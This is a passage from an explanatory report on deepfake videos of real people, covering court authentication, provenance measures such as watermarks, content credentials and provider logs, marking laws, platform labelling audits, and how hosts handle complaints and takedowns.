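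The log is an electronic record that someone must authenticate. Providers should therefore store the time of each request and a hash of each finished file in a system that a named employee can explain and certify under Rule 902(13). A hash identifies only an exact copy, so a clip that has passed through a messaging app needs other evidence, such as a surviving watermark or a comparison with the stored video.

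### The real bribe called fake

Suppose that the mayor really took the money, the builder secretly filmed it, and prosecutors charge the mayor. If the defence claims that the video is a deepfake but offers no evidence, the builder's testimony that the footage shows what happened is enough to authenticate it under Rule 901, and the draft would not change that. Jurors may distrust a builder who has made a deal with prosecutors, but they can take that into account when they decide the case.

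The builder's phone would make the recording much harder to dismiss. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert whose article appears in the committee's papers, recommends examining the source device as well as the file. A genuine video normally sits among the owner's other recordings, with consistent file names, location data and system logs. The method isn't perfect, because someone can use a phone to film a fake scene playing on a screen.

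Prosecutors would have a harder task if the builder had died and the phone was lost, leaving only a compressed copy in a relative's messages. If a loyal aide then swore that the mayor had been at a school that afternoon, the draft could require prosecutors to prove that the copy was probably genuine. They might fail, and the jury would never see a true recording of a crime. Under the existing rule, they could probably show the jury the copy by calling people who recognised the room, the clothes and the builder's ring. The higher standard protects innocent people from convincing fakes, but it also excludes some genuine recordings whose history nobody can reconstruct.

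Prosecutors might ask AI video providers whether their systems generated a clip. A provider that finds no match should not tell them the video is real, because another company's generator or an open-weight model could have produced it. Its answer should state which records it searched, what period they cover and whether it could have recognised a compressed or cropped copy.

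## Choosing provenance measures that hold up later

A provider can trace a disputed clip only if it prepared to do so when it made the video. Suppose the comedian's sketch of the mayor is generated with a visible label, a signed record of its origin, an invisible watermark and an entry in the provider's log. A stranger crops out the label and posts the clip on a social network, which strips the signed record during the upload. Someone else films the post with a phone, and a lawyer offers that recording as an exhibit. The watermark may still be readable, and the log entry is intact, but somebody has to match that entry to a blurry, tilted copy.

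### Visible labels

A visible label is text or an icon that viewers can see without special software. The provider can draw it into the frames, or the host can display it beside the player. A host's label usually isn't part of the file, so it disappears when someone downloads the video. A label in the frames survives re-encoding and screen recording if it is large enough to read, but cropping or an AI editing tool can remove it.

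Labels are weak evidence of where a clip came from, because anyone can paste a company's logo onto genuine footage. They are better evidence of what the publisher wanted viewers to understand, which would matter if, for example, a mayor sued a comedian over the clip.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are metadata in a format published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit, called a manifest, as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The software that creates a video builds the manifest in four steps:

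1. It writes the assertions, for example that a named generator created the video at a certain time.
2. It calculates a hash of the video data, leaving out the part of the file that will hold the manifest.
3. It hashes each assertion, collects the hashes in a statement called a claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate that links the key to a company or device.

Anyone can check the result with free software, which recalculates the hashes and tests the signature. Changing one pixel, or one word of an assertion, produces a mismatch. An editing program that supports the format can record its changes in a new manifest that refers to the old one. *Dream machine* (2026) describes how a photograph can carry a chain of these manifests from the camera, through Photoshop, to the platform where it appears.

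The chain breaks when a video passes through software that doesn't support the format. Cropping or re-encoding it there usually discards the manifest, and a screen recording is a new file that never had one. If the manifest survives, the hashes no longer match, but no one can tell from the mismatch alone whether a forger edited the video or a messaging app compressed it.

A valid manifest proves that whoever held the key signed the statements in it about that exact file, but those statements may still be false. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found that the Z6III camera's multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture that a different camera had taken. Even a camera without such a flaw will sign the footage it records of a screen playing a fake video of a bribe.

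### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so deleting the metadata doesn't remove it. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels of each frame and another to look for the resulting pattern. Developers train such pairs of networks on cropped, compressed and recoloured copies so that the pattern survives those changes. Other companies now use SynthID too. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found it in files from OpenAI and Runway.

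A watermark detector calculates a score for a clip, and its developer chooses how high the score must be before the tool reports a watermark. For example, a detector might read 100 binary digits from a clip and compare them with a secret pattern. An unmarked clip should match about 50 by chance. A clean marked clip would match all 100, but compressing it or filming it as it plays on a screen would cause the detector to misread some digits.

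| Matches needed to report a watermark | False alarms on unmarked clips | Marked clips found if 20% of digits are misread | Marked clips found if 30% are misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | About 1 in 3.5 million | 91% | 16% |
| 65 of 100 | About 1 in 570 | More than 99% | 88% |

The lower threshold finds far more damaged copies but flags one unmarked clip in 570. A host choosing which posts to review can accept that error rate, but a court should want the higher threshold. The figures assume that unmarked clips match the pattern at random, like coin tosses, which a developer has to confirm on real footage. Independent error rates for SynthID on video are scarce, so an expert who relied on it in court would probably need Google's own test results.

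Deliberate attacks do more damage than ordinary compression. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, published UnMarker, an attack on image watermarks that works without access to the detector. After the attack, even the most resistant scheme they tested was detectable only 43% of the time. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, looked for detection tools from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

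A readable watermark proves that a particular company's tool generated or processed the file, but not that the event never happened. If the builder secretly filmed a real bribe and then used an AI editor to brighten the picture, the brightened copy might carry a watermark. An ally of the mayor could also deliberately run the genuine recording through an AI tool and circulate the marked copy as proof that the video is fake. A court that sees a watermark should therefore ask for the earliest copy and compare the two.

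### Logs and fingerprints

A provider's log records what happened on the provider's own system, so users can't alter the log by changing the file. Matching a file to its log entry is difficult because a hash identifies only exact copies, and few clips reach court unchanged.

A perceptual fingerprint can match altered copies of a video. Software reduces selected frames to a short list of numbers describing their broad features, such as the pattern of light and dark areas, so similar pictures produce similar numbers. The provider fingerprints the exhibit and searches its log for close matches. Re-encoding barely changes the numbers. Filming a screen that is playing the video changes them more, and a tight crop or mirroring can defeat a simple system.

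Fingerprints can also match the wrong clip. Two users who request videos of the same mayor in the same office may receive similar clips, and a genuine recording made there might resemble both. A person should therefore compare the exhibit with the stored video before the provider reports a match.

Only the provider can run this search, and a provider that the mayor is suing has a reason to find nothing. It can make its records more credible by calculating a hash of the whole log each day and sending it to an outside company. If an employee later changed an old entry, the log's hash would no longer match the one the outside company holds.

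### Matching records to the court's question

| Measure | Who can check it | What it can support | After cropping | After re-encoding | After screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Any viewer | What the publisher told viewers | Often gone | Usually readable | Readable if it was in the frame |
| Content credentials | Anyone with free software | Authenticity if a camera signed them, fabrication if a generator did | Lost or invalid in most software | Lost or invalid in most software | Lost |
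| Watermark | Whoever has the detector | Use of one company's AI tool | Often readable | Often readable | Sometimes readable |
| Log and fingerprint | The provider | Fabrication, with a time and an account | Harder to match | Usually possible to match | Harder to match |

A watermark or a matching log entry helps the party who says a video is fake, because it could supply the evidence of fabrication that draft Rule 901(c) would require from that party. A camera's signed record helps the party who says the video is genuine. If the builder's phone had signed the recording, an expert could testify that the file had not changed since the phone made it, but the builder would still have to explain what the camera was pointing at.

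### What it means to find no mark

Suppose that 10% of disputed clips are synthetic. Generators mark 60% of the synthetic ones, and 70% of those marks survive until someone tests the file, so 42% of synthetic clips carry a readable mark. Among 1,000 disputed clips, a perfect detector would find marks on 42 of the 100 fakes and on none of the 900 genuine recordings. That leaves 958 clips without a readable mark, including 58 fakes:

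58 ÷ (58 + 900) ≈ 6%

Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 10% to about 6%. Finding a mark changes the odds far more. If the detector wrongly flags one genuine recording in 1,000, about 98% of flagged clips are fake. If it wrongly flags one in 100, the figure falls to 82%, so the detection threshold matters.

Forgers can also choose their tools. If most of them use open-weight models or remove the marks, perhaps only 10% of fakes in court would carry a readable mark, and finding no mark would lower the chance of a fake only to about 9%. The absence of a mark would be highly informative only if nearly all generators added marks that nearly always survived. If 95% of fakes were marked and 95% of those marks survived, the chance would drop to about 1%.

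Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the EU's marking rules don't require anyone to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026. Older AI-generated clips may therefore have no watermark, so when a provider's detection tool finds none, it should report "no watermark found" and never "authentic".

### What to keep and for how long

A provider can't keep everything forever, and it shouldn't want to. The periods below are suggestions based on how long claimants have to sue.

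| Record | Use in a dispute | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Time, account number, model version, file hash, fingerprint and watermark identifier | Connects an exhibit to a request | Five years |
| Prompt, uploads and finished video, if they depict a real person | Shows what the user asked for and allows a comparison by eye | 18 months |
| The same material for other requests | Seldom needed | 90 days |
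| Consent terms and label settings | Shows whether the person agreed and whether the original had a label | Five years after the consent ends |
| Watermark keys, old detector versions and signing certificates | Makes old files readable | As long as any log entry that depends on them |

Most US states give people between one and three years to sue for defamation, and the NO FAKES bill would allow three years from discovery. A lawsuit can itself last years, so it is reasonable to keep the short record for five years. Keeping prompts and videos for 18 months covers New York's one-year limit on privacy claims and leaves some time for the lawyers to make contact. Once the provider learns of a dispute, it should suspend deletion of anything relevant.

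Storage costs favour the same division. A generator that makes a million clips a day and keeps a two-kilobyte record of each adds about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one cheap disk. Keeping all the videos, at five megabytes each, would add about 1,800 terabytes a year.

The employee who certifies the log under Rule 902(13) may not be able to explain a watermark's error rates. That requires someone who knows the test data, possibly a separate expert. Neither witness can say whether the mayor ever took a bribe. Providers also need a plan for reading the marks from products they close, because people will keep finding Sora clips, for example, for years.

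### Marking laws in December 2026

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers mark AI output and make detection possible | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users visibly disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large providers embed hidden marks, offer a visible label and supply a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
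| California AB 853, platforms | Large platforms detect provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 853, cameras | New devices offer users a hidden record of origin | 1 January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | Providers add visible and metadata labels, and platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 |

The European grace period for older systems has just ended. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives both dates for Article 50(2). Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

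The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that marking a file isn't enough if nobody can detect the mark. The marks should withstand both common alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible. But providers don't have to keep a full history of each file, so a company could comply with Article 50 and still be unable to tell a court which account requested the mayor clip.

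Article 50(4) requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes in a way that viewers can notice without tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. That exemption may cover the stranger who reposts the sketch as a leak. A professional comedian isn't exempt but can use a less intrusive disclosure if the work is evidently satirical. Under the guidelines, this lighter rule doesn't cover works that the audience might misread. The deadpan bribe sketch may therefore need an ordinary label, while the version with a receipt for "one bribe" is more likely to qualify for the lighter rule.

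A voluntary code of practice gives providers one way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The code calls for both signed metadata and a watermark, while fingerprinting and logging are optional, according to the press standards body IPTC (2026). Signatories must offer free detection, and by 2 February 2027 they must provide a way to find the right detector without trying every company's. Such a lookup would help a court clerk more than any improvement in the watermarks.

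California's Act covers publicly accessible generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Users can choose whether to add the visible label, and a hoaxer will decline it. The hidden disclosure is compulsory and must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. It must also include a unique identifier, which could lead an investigator straight to a log entry. The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853* delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added the later duties for platforms and camera makers.

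In 2026, Governor Newsom signed a California law that, like New York's, requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated actors, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*.

China's measures include more detailed rules than the others for how platforms handle uncertainty. A platform that finds an AI label in a file's metadata must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the metadata has no label but the user declares the use of AI, the platform describes the content as possibly generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, it describes the content as suspected to be generated. Rule-writers elsewhere could adopt these three levels, because they let a platform act on weak evidence without overstating it. The measures also allow providers to supply a video without a visible label at a user's request, but providers must make the user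 responsible for labelling it and keep a record for at least six months.

### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

In a 2025 Washington Post test, described in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the content credentials on an uploaded AI video. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. That October, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of the 516 AI-generated posts it had published across five platforms. Two later audits found higher rates:

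| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 audit | Labelled in the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About one third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The March figures come from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram's apparent jump may be partly due to the choice of files, since Indicator used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, while the September test used ten. A sample of 17 is also very small.

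Some failures occurred because the host's software looked for a different mark from the one on the image. Meta AI marked its images with a standard metadata field that Instagram could recognise but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026).

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but not those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own AI label to the downloaded file. These results are the best current evidence that signed metadata alone won't last, because each test file went through a real platform.

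They then examined posts they had found by searching for subjects such as wars, floods and politicians. Experts identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the true labelling rate for similar material could plausibly be from a fifth to nearly half. The experts also counted only videos with clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing ones. Across the whole sample, the median view count was 160,000 among deepfakes with available figures.

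Advertisers seem to disclose even less. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection and so has an interest in finding undisclosed AI. Its flags may include mistakes, but even if half were wrong, only about one in 850 of the correctly flagged files would have disclosed AI use.

### How labels change what people believe

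A fake video can still influence viewers after a label tells them it is fake. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the confession after a warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. A labelled clip of the mayor taking cash might therefore still damage the mayor's reputation, which supports refusing to generate the most plausible scenes.

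AI labels can also reduce belief in true statements. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The study didn't test video, but the result suggests that mistakenly putting an AI label on genuine footage of the mayor taking a bribe would make viewers less likely to believe it.

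Labelling only some fakes can make the others more credible. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false headlines that didn't. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research with a similar result for misleading AI content. At the labelling rates in their audit, most high-risk deepfakes would be unlabelled and could gain credibility this way.

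Viewers can also come to distrust genuine video that has no label. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that general warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos without making them better at telling real from fake. A host should therefore label specific clips rather than show a banner warning that any video might be AI. It should also avoid a "no AI detected" badge, because viewers would take it as proof that a clip is genuine, and a missing AI mark can't prove that.

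### Privacy and honest users

Provenance marks can expose the people who make or record a video. A satirist in a country that jails critics would be in danger if every clip contained an account name. The builder who secretly filmed a real bribe might not want the file to reveal the phone's serial number and location.

A mark doesn't have to name anyone, though. IPTC reports that the European code encourages richer metadata only if it leaves out privacy-sensitive information, and California's free detection tools may reveal which system made a file but not who used it. A random identifier that only the provider can connect to an account serves a court just as well as a name. The remaining danger is that police or a hostile litigant can demand the provider's log. Providers can limit what is disclosed by deleting prompts on schedule and insisting on a court order before identifying an account.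 People who switch off their camera's signature for safety also need courts to accept that an unsigned recording may be genuine.

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) argues more broadly that the deepfake threat behind the EU rules never really materialised, and that the rules burden people who use AI properly. He says a watermark reduces every use of AI to a yes-or-no answer, which gives people who dislike AI a way to accuse others of cheating. He was writing mainly about watermarks in text.

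His point about burden applies to video too, because determined hoaxers remove the marks that honest users leave in place. Studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI labels can reduce engagement, so creators who disclose AI use may lose viewers. A film-maker whose work is wrongly labelled may also be unable to appeal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered appeals when they mislabelled human work as AI. YouTube has since let creators remove labels added by its internal detection system, though not those based on more reliable signals.

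His claim that the threat never materialised is much less convincing for video of real people, because Grok produced millions of sexualised images. Marks also expose careless hoaxers, who don't bother to remove them.

Labels that describe how AI was used would answer much of the objection to yes-or-no marks. "AI reduced background noise" and "AI generated this scene" give viewers very different reasons for caution, and the provider's software has the information to tell them apart when it creates the file. The EU guidelines already treat noise reduction and colour correction as too minor to turn a recording into a deepfake. A provider can make a similar distinction by using its visible label only for changes to what people in the video appear to do or say, and recording smaller edits only in the metadata.

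## Handling complaints after a video is published

When the mayor complains about the bribe clip, the host can see things the generator could not: the caption, the account that posted it and how many people have watched. It still may not know whether the mayor took the money. A complaint procedure therefore has to separate the cases a moderator can decide by watching the video from those that depend on facts elsewhere. A host can work in this order:

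1. Receive the complaint, give it a number and save a copy of the file.
2. Check that the complainant is the person shown or represents them.
3. Classify the claim.
4. Remove the video, label it, limit its spread or leave it up.
5. Tell the poster what happened and why.
6. Hear an appeal.
7. Search for copies.
8. Preserve the file and the records for a possible lawsuit.

### Receiving a complaint

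The most useful official guidance covers only intimate images, but much of it would also work for other complaints. The FTC, which enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty, suggests letting people report an image directly from the post and giving people without an account an easy way to report it too. Each request should get a number so that the victim, the platform and the police know they are discussing the same image. The platform should then tell the person that it has removed the image or explain why it hasn't.

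*May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the FTC's chairman went "beyond the plain text of the statute" in letters asking companies to make removal requests easy to submit and to give them tracking numbers. Hosts have their own reason to do this, because the FTC (2026) expects platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance, and a numbered, timed record of each request is the obvious way to do so.

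According to Orrick, a victim's request under the Act needs only a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. The victim doesn't have to prove that the image is fake. A form for other complaints should also have a field for what is wrong with the video, because a moderator can't tell from "this is AI" whether a mayor objects to an accusation, an advertisement or a joke.

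### Checking who is complaining

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it. One said it impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta left the video up, and that user appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not.

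In the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta explains that it had no indication the woman in the video was a real person because she hadn't reported it herself. Meta says a report from her would have been enough to remove the video. It also says it doesn't generally rely on reports from friends because it can't verify that they speak for the person shown, and false reports could lead it to remove images that consenting adults chose to share.

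In June 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It proposed letting users name "connected accounts", such as relatives or trusted friends, who could report intimate images for them. It also wants Meta to treat sexualised AI impersonation of a real person as nonconsensual by default.

Connected accounts would help people who plan ahead, but not someone who has never used Instagram. A host could instead hide a sexual video after any plausible report, then seek confirmation from the person shown. A consenting performer might lose a day or two of views, but a victim would avoid exposure during the check. The host would need to stop accepting reports from anyone who repeatedly made false ones.

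Most other complaints allow time to check the complainant's identity first. A reply from the town's official email address is good evidence that a complaint comes from the mayor's office. Demanding a passport from every complainant would deter people who are already being harassed.

### Matching speed and proof to the claim

| Claim | What decides it | Suggested first response | If doubt remains |
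|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfake | The video and the lack of consent | Hide within hours, remove within 48 hours | Keep it hidden |
| Unauthorised advertisement | Whether the post sells something and whether the person agreed | Pause paid promotion the same day | Ask the advertiser for the licence |
| Defamation or false light | Whether the event happened and how the post presents it | Label and stop recommending it the same day | Keep the label and invite evidence from both sides |
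| Realistic replica with no sale or accusation | Realism, local law and whether it is parody or news | Review within a week | Label it and leave it up, unless local law requires consent |

A moderator can see that a video is sexual, and the complaint shows that the person depicted did not consent. The moderator has little else to investigate, because it doesn't matter whether viewers believe the video is real. The Oversight Board notes that Britain gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images and India gives them 24.

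An advertising complaint depends on the video's commercial context. The host often knows more about that context than the mayor does, since it may have sold the advertising space and can see who paid. A genuine licensee can answer the complaint by sending the contract. Complaints about posts outside paid ad space are harder to judge, because an influencer may have a private deal with the camera company.

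Defamation complaints are the hardest for moderators to judge, because rewatching a clip of a mayor taking a bribe won't reveal where the mayor was that day. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 and its regulations let websites handle complaints about anonymous posts without deciding whether the posts are true. A website that receives a proper complaint has 48 hours to forward it to the poster, who then has five days to reply. If the poster doesn't reply, the website must remove the post to keep its statutory defence. If the poster stands by the post and gives the website a name and address, the website can leave it up and let the two sides go to court.

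A hoaxer would probably stay silent and a comedian would probably reply, so the procedure often sorts them correctly. But five days is a long time for a plausible bribe clip to circulate, especially before an election. A host that follows this model should label the clip and stop recommending it during the wait.

### Removing, labelling or slowing a video

The Board's decision closest to the mayor's case concerns a Labour councillor in Scotland. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video of her saying refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor reported it herself. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the company left the video up without a label because its rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" doesn't protect adult public figures and the video seemed intended as comedy.

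The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (September 2026) ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. A majority thought the video's falsity alone justified only a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

The councillor therefore won because of the fake's claims about other people. If it had shown her taking an envelope of cash, it would have stayed on Facebook with a label under the majority's reasoning. A label is too weak a response to a fabricated crime presented as real footage. Many viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments still relied on a fake confession after a warning, and platforms often fail to apply labels. A host with solid evidence of fabrication should remove such a post, even if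 the subject is a politician. If the host has only the politician's denial, a label is the better choice.

The Board decided a second case the same day, about a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better education on menstrual health. Someone had altered a news interview so that she appeared to announce an official health job and give dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company's rule on manipulated imagery didn't cover invented conduct. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as bullying. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the video was one of a series of fakes, some with tens of millions of views.

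Kitson reports that the Board wants Meta to extend the rule to private people shown saying or doing things they never said or did. Under American law, the campaigner's complaint resembles a false light claim. The proposed rule would be easier to apply than false light because a moderator wouldn't have to decide whether the video was highly offensive.

The Board also wants Meta to rank high-risk content lower in feeds and put warning screens in front of some AI videos. These measures suit cases where nobody can yet establish the truth. In November 2025 the Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave up an altered video of a protest supporting the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, but said the video needed a high-risk label (Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*). It took the same approach in March 2026 to a fake video from the Israel–Iran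 conflict (Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*). That video showed buildings and no identifiable person, so nobody's reputation was at stake.

An age limit is the wrong response to a sexual deepfake. After reviewing one such video on Instagram, Meta's experts restricted it to adults. Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that the harm to the woman depicted is the same whatever the viewer's age.

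### Telling the poster and hearing an appeal

YouTube lets people complain about realistic AI versions of their face or voice through its privacy process. It notifies the uploader and may give them 48 hours to trim, blur or remove the material before its staff review the complaint (YouTube). The uploader receives the video's URL and the relevant timestamps but not the complainant's name (YouTube). Withholding the name protects the complainant less when only one person appears in the video.

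YouTube's reviewers consider whether the video is synthetic and labeled as such, whether viewers can identify the person, how realistic it is, and whether it is parody or satire, according to Engadget's *New YouTube policy lets you request the removal of AI-generated content*. Giving the uploader time to edit makes sense for a video of a mayor at a fictional lunch, but not for a forged nude, where the delay would use up the entire period the law allows for removal.

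The European Union's Digital Services Act sets a higher standard for notice and appeals. Platforms must give reasons when they remove a post or reduce its visibility, and posters have at least six months to challenge the decision. Software alone can't decide the challenge. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules. The duty to disclose reduced visibility is valuable because posters can't appeal a restriction they don't know about.

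A different reviewer should hear the appeal and consider any evidence the poster supplies, such as the full sketch, the original label or the mayor's written consent. Sexual material should stay hidden until the appeal ends. If the poster credibly claims satire and the host can't decide within a day or two, the host should restore the video with a label.

### Searching for copies and new versions

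Victims don't have to report every duplicate of an intimate image, because platforms must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. Orrick says it is unclear what counts as reasonable. The FTC suggests storing a hash of each removed image to block new uploads. It also encourages platforms to share hashes with StopNCII.org for adults and with NCMEC's Take It Down service for minors, so other sites can block the image too.

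Automatic blocking is riskier for defamation because the same footage may appear in the comedian's original sketch, a cropped "leak" and a news report exposing the hoax, and only the leak makes the false claim. A host can use fingerprints to find these posts, but a person should check the context of each. Meta makes a similar distinction in the campaigner case, promising to act where it can on content that is identical "and in the same context".

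YouTube's likeness detection can find new fakes because it searches for a person's face, whereas fingerprinting searches for known footage. According to YouTube's page on the tool, a channel owner or manager over 18 enrolls by submitting a government-issued ID and a short video of their face, which YouTube can take up to five days to verify. Software then scans each newly uploaded video once for a match. If it finds one, the enrolled person can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright claim, or archive the match and leave the video online.

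According to Okumoko (2026), YouTube launched its likeness detection tool with a Hollywood talent agency in December 2024 and opened it to any adult with a channel in May 2026. Between those dates, YouTube started a pilot for government officials, candidates and journalists (YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*) and admitted entertainers without channels (YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026)). The mayor could therefore enrol. The tool still isn't available in some countries.

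The tool matches faces but not yet voices, and because it scans new uploads, it won't find a clip posted before the mayor enrolled. It can also return genuine footage, which YouTube says people can't remove under its privacy policies. A match doesn't lead to automatic removal, because reviewers still consider parody and satire. They should, since a face match can't identify either.

People who enrol must give YouTube biometric data to find misuse of their faces. The company says it immediately discards data on other faces, and deletes an enrolled person's face template if they turn the feature off. Someone who doesn't want to enrol can still report a video by hand.

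### Preserving what was removed

A host that removes a video from public view should keep, as evidence, the original upload, the caption, the posting and removal times, the view count, the account's details and all correspondence about the complaint. The caption helps show what the poster claimed, the view count helps in assessing damages, and the complaint's date shows when the host learned of the problem. The retention periods suggested for a provider's records also suit a host, but the host should suspend deletion once a lawsuit is likely.

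Intimate images need tighter controls. A host can encrypt them, let only a few named employees open them, and record each access. US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC and preserve the reported material securely for a year. Staff should follow that process and make no other copies.

A provider can keep records without giving them to everyone who asks. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councillor in Delaware tried to identify someone who had criticised him anonymously online. The state's supreme court ruled against him, holding that a claimant must produce substantial evidence for the parts of a defamation claim within their control before unmasking a critic. The mayor could meet that standard more easily with travel records and a provider's log showing that someone had requested the scene.

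### The danger of wrongful removal

Critics of the NO FAKES bill say it would create a "heckler's veto", letting a person who dislikes a lawful video get it removed by sending a notice. NetChoice says the bill would give platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much. EFF and other civil society groups argued that platforms would remove videos before checking the complaints. A mayor could exploit this by reporting a comedian's sketch as an unauthorised replica.

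The critics point to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects hosts from copyright liability if they promptly remove material after a notice. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google Search. About 4% of the requests targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter raised questions about their validity.

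Content ID, YouTube's automated system for finding copyrighted material, made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% but won about 60% of those disputes, reversing some 2.2 million claims. The low dispute rate may mean that most claims were correct, or that many uploaders didn't bother to dispute wrong ones. Likeness complaints are harder to assess than claims about copied songs, so their error rate could be higher.

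The usual reply to this objection is that speakers can file a counter-notice. TechFreedom's *The NO FAKES Act Threatens Free Speech Online* complains that the bill leaves speakers no recourse except expensive litigation. The amended bill provides a counter-notice, but the notary requirement and two-week wait make it a poor remedy for topical satire. Copyright law has a similar delay of 10 to 14 business days, and Urban and her colleagues found that people rarely used its counter-notices.

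Penalties for false claims work best against people a court can reach. In 2013, a press officer for the British group Straight Pride UK used a copyright notice to get a student journalist's blog post taken down. A US court awarded the journalist and the blog's host about $25,000 in 2015, but the press officer never appeared in the case.

Proving bad faith is difficult too. After Universal Music had YouTube remove a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, an appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal* (2015) that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice. But an honest belief that the use isn't fair is enough, even if it is unreasonable. CDT (2025) criticised an earlier version of NO FAKES for the same weakness in its good-faith review. A more practical penalty is to refuse further notices from repeat abusers, as the European rules require hosts to do after a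 warning.

### How long victims wait

Hosts also make the opposite mistake and leave up material they should remove. In a 2024 study, researchers led by Li Qiwei at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. The study predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty for platforms, so X may act faster now. But it shows that a legal duty can produce quick removals where a nonconsensual nudity report to the same company does not.

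Platforms can also close complaints without anyone reading them. ABC News' *Meta's Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update* reported in 2024 that Meta automatically closed both a complaint about a fake nude of an Indian public figure, after 48 hours, and the appeal that followed. No human reviewed the reports about the woman on Instagram or the Scottish councillor either. The Board ruled about nine months after the video of the woman appeared and ten months after the video of the councillor.

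An election doesn't guarantee that platforms will handle complaints faster. On 4 November 2025, a Facebook page posted a fake video of Péter Magyar, then a Hungarian opposition candidate. Hundreds of users reported it, but Meta neither removed nor labelled it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*. The Board later dropped the case because the video had come down. By then, the election was over and Magyar was prime minister, as WITNESS (2026) notes.

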